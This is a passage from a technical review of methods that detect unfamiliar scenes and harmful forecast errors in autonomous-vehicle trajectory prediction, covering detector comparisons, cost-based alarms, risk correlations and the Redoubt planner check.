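Retraining the forecaster on the new city would solve part of this, but the engineers would need a new threshold. The gradient's length depends on the decoder's weights, so a value that was high for the old decoder may be ordinary for the new one. They would also have to check again whether high or low scores indicate unfamiliar scenes, since the direction often reversed on Argoverse.

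Lyu and colleagues score motorway scenes by forecast error. They set the share of scenes to treat as outliers rather than a fixed threshold. They tried 10%, 15% and 20%. The ranking of scenes hardly changed, but the 20% setting flags twice as many scenes as the 10% setting. They chose 15%, although there is no evidence in the recordings that 15% of scenes are abnormal.

### Unfamiliar scenes and wrong forecasts

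A useful alarm could mean that the scene is unfamiliar, that the forecast will be wrong, or that the error will matter to the vehicle's plan. These conditions often don't occur together. A car driving down a straight street in a new city is in an unfamiliar place, but its path is easy to forecast. At a familiar junction, a driver may turn unexpectedly and make the forecast wrong. The error is harmless if the driver turns away from the vehicle, but dangerous if the driver turns across its path.

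A similar confusion exists in image classification. *Position* argues that methods built on a classifier's uncertainty or features don't test whether an image is unlike the training data, because a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat or a dog.

Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, tested how well several detectors recognise forecasts with large errors. One forecaster was a neural network trained on recorded driving. The other, a planning-based forecaster, assumed that drivers try to make progress, keep to their lane and avoid collisions, and calculated a path that met those aims. The system used the network by default and switched to the planning-based forecaster whenever a detector predicted a large error.

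They compared four kinds of detector:

- An ensemble of five networks, which triggers a switch when the networks disagree about a car's final position.
- A discriminator, which learns to tell real driving histories from artificial ones and treats a history that looks artificial as unfamiliar.
- A classifier, which receives the scene and the forecast and learns to recognise forecasts whose error is more than two standard deviations above the training average.
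- An outcome check, which compares the forecast with what the driver does over the next 5 or 30 time steps.

In one test, the training data contained only cars that left a roundabout by a particular exit, and the test data included all exits.

| Detector | Correct decisions | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None, always the network | – | 2.96 m |
| None, always the planning-based forecaster | – | 0.80 m |
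| Ensemble | 83% | 1.27 m |
| Discriminator | 85% | 0.91 m |
| Classifier | 85% | 0.68 m |
| Outcome check, 5 steps | 89% | 0.82 m |
| Outcome check, 30 steps | 100% | 0.62 m |

The 30-step check was perfect because the forecast covers 30 steps, so the whole outcome is known by then. Among the detectors that act immediately, the classifier gave the lowest error, and it did so again on new maps and with noisy input. The number of correct decisions can be misleading, since the 5-step check made more of them than the classifier but left a larger error, possibly because it missed some of the worst forecasts.

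The classifier learned only from familiar scenes, where the network also sometimes failed. These failures were often recognisable, as when the predicted path left the road or ignored a stop sign. Sun and colleagues warn that the classifier could miss a forecast that is wrong but plausible. In their survey, Wang and colleagues add that the method depends on later failures resembling those in the training data. The ensemble did poorly because its members often agreed on the same wrong forecast.

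Both forecasters were simple and received the route each car was going to follow. A modern network probably predicts fewer paths that leave the road, which would give a classifier fewer obvious signs of a bad forecast. The result still agrees with what Wiederer and colleagues found on Shifts, where a network trained to predict forecast error was good at finding bad forecasts and close to chance at recognising new cities. If the main aim is to predict whether a forecast will fail, it makes sense to train a detector on failed forecasts. No published comparison appears to include both such a classifier and the gradient score.

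### Errors that matter to the vehicle's plan

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that ignores harmless errors. It uses the planner's cost function, which is higher in worse or less safe situations, such as being very close to another car.

The forecaster samples $M$ possible futures for another road user. For each later moment, the planner calculates a cost for every sample, and the detector sorts these costs from lowest to highest, $\hat{c}^1 \le \dots \le \hat{c}^M$. When that moment arrives, the planner calculates the actual cost $c^*$, and the detector raises an alarm if

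$$c^* \ge \hat{c}^{\,M-n}$$

With $n = 0$, the detector raises an alarm only if the actual cost is at least as high as every predicted cost. A larger $n$ makes it more sensitive. If a car unexpectedly turns into the vehicle's lane, the cost rises above the predictions and triggers an alarm, but if the car turns away, the cost falls and there is no alarm.

Farid and colleagues call a cost anomalous if it lies in the top share $p$ of the predicted distribution. A false alarm then requires that no more than $n$ of the samples fall in that top share, so its probability is at most

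$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{M}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{M-i}$$

For $p = 5\%$ and $n = 0$, this is $0.95^M$, which drops below 5% with 59 samples. The matching limit on missed anomalies is one minus the same sum, or about 95%. The theory can therefore guarantee few false alarms or few misses, but not both. However, engineers can choose $M$ and $n$ without any recorded anomalies.

For the main test, a planner drove through 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset and simulator for vehicle planning. People compared plots of the forecast and actual paths in 2,568 forecast periods and marked the errors that mattered to the vehicle. About 90 of the periods, or 3.5%, contained such an error. The last column below is calculated from that share and the published error rates.

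| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Misses | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost against predicted costs | 94.6% | 8.4% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Partial test for worsening costs | 93.2% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 16% |
| Uniform test for worsening costs | 91.2% | 10.6% | 11.5% | 23% |
| Time to collision | 86.4% | 17.3% | 13.7% | 15% |
| Reachability (could a hostile driver cause a collision?) | 86.2% | 23.7% | 7.2% | 12% |
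| Likelihood of the actual path | 69.3% | 45.9% | 24.5% | 6% |

The likelihood detector responds to any unlikely movement, and most of these movements were harmless. Farid and colleagues found the same in recordings of human drivers, none of which contained a collision. The likelihood detector flagged 58.5% of the forecast periods, an alarm for times to collision below one second flagged 17.4%, and their own detector flagged 5% to 6%.

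Even with the best detector, nearly three of four alarms were false. Farid and colleagues also chose the thresholds in the table using the labelled test data, which a vehicle on the road wouldn't have. When they set their detector in advance to miss at most 5% of anomalies, it missed 13.9% of the errors that people had marked. These people considered much more than the top 5% of costs a problem, and the best threshold was roughly the top 35%. The guarantee applies to a statistical definition of an anomaly, which may not match what people consider harmful.

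This detector also has to wait for the actual cost. It checks every step of the forecast, so it can respond as soon as the cost rises, but by then the other car has already begun the unexpected movement. A score that uses only the observed past could warn earlier, but it can't show whether the coming error will matter.

### Large errors and physical danger

Lyu and colleagues checked whether scenes with large forecast errors were also physically risky. They used 28,982 five-second scenes from a 640-metre stretch of American motorway, each with one central vehicle and up to six neighbours. A transformer forecast the second half of each scene from the first. The error for each vehicle at each moment was its position error plus half its speed error, and the largest of these represented the scene. An isolation forest then turned these errors into anomaly scores.

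They used Spearman's correlation to compare the scores with five measures of risk. The correlation is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 when they have no consistent relation.

| Measure of risk | Correlation with the anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Harsh closing on another vehicle | 0.31 |
| Variation in relative speed | 0.30 |
| Shortest time to collision | −0.24 |
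| Smallest gap to another vehicle | −0.16 |
| Sideways movement | 0.14 |

All five correlations have the expected sign, since a short time to collision and a small gap mean more risk. But they are weak, and no way of combining the errors gave a correlation above 0.31. Averaging the errors over a scene instead of taking the largest reduced the correlation with harsh closing to 0.09, so brief, large errors were more informative than moderate errors throughout a scene.

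The method flagged 2,832 scenes, of which 1,932 had a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. It missed 1,575 of the 3,507 scenes below that limit, or 45%. A dangerous scene can still be predictable, for example when one car follows another too closely.

The forecast errors also picked out 388 scenes that neither the time to collision nor an isolation forest on simple physical measurements had flagged. In one, a car drifted sideways and the driver behind braked hard, although the time to collision never became short. Lyu and colleagues attribute the weak correlations partly to such cases, which the usual measures can miss because they mostly cover two vehicles at a time. That is plausible, but the scenes have no independent danger labels, so it isn't clear how many of the 388 were risky.

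Navarro and colleagues found that forecast errors and collision rates can move in opposite directions. They retrained five forecasting models for each of three ways of splitting the same Waymo scenes, then compared familiar scenes with held-out ones. Their collision rate, which describes forecasts rather than real crashes, is the share of scenes in which a forecast path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's true path.

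| Held-out scenes | Change in displacement error | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many irrelevant road users, removed for the test | +24% | −22% |
| High risk for the vehicle | +14% | +26% |
| Distinctive road layouts | +13% | −5% |

On the distinctive roads, the forecasts were less accurate, but the forecast paths hit other road users slightly less often. In the scenes with many irrelevant road users, part of the drop in collisions may be due to removing vehicles that a forecast path could have hit. Displacement error rose by almost the same amount in the high-risk scenes as on the distinctive roads, but the collision rate in the high-risk scenes rose by a quarter, so the average displacement error can't distinguish these two cases.

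Navarro and colleagues tested only forecasters, but researchers could use their splits to test any of the scores. They would train both the forecaster and the new decoder on the familiar part of each split and calculate an AUROC for the held-out part. A random split of the same scenes would serve as a control, where the AUROC should be close to 50%. They could then check whether higher scores within the held-out scenes go with larger forecast errors or more collisions.

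A score that flagged the distinctive roads but not the high-risk scenes would detect unfamiliar places rather than danger. The split with irrelevant road users needs an extra check, because a detector might be responding only to the missing vehicles. Scoring the same held-out scenes with all vehicles present would test this.

### What to do after an alarm

After an alarm, the vehicle could slow down and keep a larger distance, switch to a simpler forecaster or planner, ask a person for help, or just save the recording. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response. In the example with 19 correct and 495 false alarms, there are about 26 false alarms for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if its benefit in an unfamiliar scene is more than 26 times the harm it does in a familiar one.

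Sun and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation for switching forecasters. In the roundabout test, the planning-based forecaster's error was 0.19 metres higher than the network's in familiar scenes and 2.16 metres lower in unfamiliar ones. Switching reduces the average error if the share of correct alarms is greater than

$$\frac{0.19}{0.19 + 2.16} \approx 8\%$$

The same calculation gives 42% for the new maps and 7% for noisy input. If only 4% of alarms were correct, switching after every alarm would make the forecasts worse on average in all three tests. This assumes that the flagged scenes are typical of their kind. If the network did worse than usual in the familiar scenes that triggered false alarms, switching would do less harm.

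In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe two other ways to combine forecasters. A method called APE switches between a learned forecaster and one that assumes constant velocity, using a network trained on how well each performed. RuleFuser blends a learned model with a rule-based planner, giving the planner more influence when the learned model's uncertainty is higher. This works only if that uncertainty rises in unfamiliar scenes, and in forecasting models it often doesn't.

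Even slowing down can be risky, because a car that brakes for no visible reason can surprise the driver behind. More false alarms would be acceptable if the car slowed slightly after each one than if it made an emergency stop.

Remote help is practical only with far fewer false alarms. With one score every five seconds and a 5% false-alarm rate, each vehicle would call an operator unnecessarily every 100 seconds on average. An operator also needs time to understand the scene, so remote help is better suited to a vehicle that can wait safely than to one about to collide. Gathering more evidence before calling would reduce the number of calls but delay help further.

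Saving the recording is the most promising use for a weak score. In the example, 4% of flagged scenes are unfamiliar, compared with 1% of all scenes, so engineers who review flagged recordings would find nearly four times as many unfamiliar scenes as in a random sample of the same size. A false alarm takes up only some storage and a reviewer's time. In their survey, Wang and colleagues recommend a cycle in which developers label the unfamiliar scenes and add them to the next training set.

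### Checking both the scene and the plan

In *REDOUBT*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined an input check for motion planning with a check of the planned path. Their system, Redoubt, treats a situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the planner's decision is reliable. They tested it with four learned planners on nuPlan.

The input check is similar to Wiederer and colleagues' latent Gaussian mixture, but it uses latent vectors from the planner's encoder instead of a forecaster's and estimates their density with a more flexible model called flow matching. This model learns to turn samples from a simple distribution into realistic latent vectors, and running it backwards gives the density of a new vector. Redoubt combines this density with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

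The other check is a network that predicts whether the planned path will cause a collision or leave the drivable area. The training data had no labels for these violations, so the researchers created labels from the distance between the vehicle's planned positions and the nearest obstacle or road edge.

For the input check, the more common half of nuPlan's scenario types, which make up 95% of the data, counted as familiar. The average AUROC over the four planners was 82% to 85%, depending on how the simulation was run. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar scenes, the check caught 39% to 45% of unfamiliar ones. About 30% of alarms would be correct if 5% of scenes were unfamiliar, as in the full dataset, but only 7% to 8% would be if 1% of scenes were unfamiliar.

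These AUROCs don't show that Redoubt is better than the gradient score. The latent Gaussian mixture averaged 74% to 76% in the same tests but only 57% on Shifts, so rare scenario types in nuPlan are probably easier to recognise than new cities.

Predicting bad decisions was harder. When the other vehicles in the simulation reacted to the planner's car, the AUROC was 76% for collisions and 79% for leaving the drivable area. If the check had been set to catch 95% of the collisions that the planner caused, it would also have flagged 58% of the runs without such a collision.

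Using both checks, Redoubt caught 90.5% of potentially unsafe situations, compared with 55% and 66% for two simpler methods. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues counted every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even if the planner handled it well. Familiar scenes with a driving violation contributed only 1.2 of the 90.5 percentage points. The researchers also don't report a false-alarm rate for the combined system, which matters because a detector that flagged every scene would catch 100% of the unsafe ones.

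Redoubt took between 3 and 11 milliseconds per decision, fast enough to run alongside the planner. Its developers suggest using it to request a takeover or switching it on only in high-risk areas, but they did not test whether either makes driving safer. Researchers could run such a test in the simulator by making the planner slow down after every alarm, then comparing its collisions and journey times with those of the same planner slowing down equally often at random.
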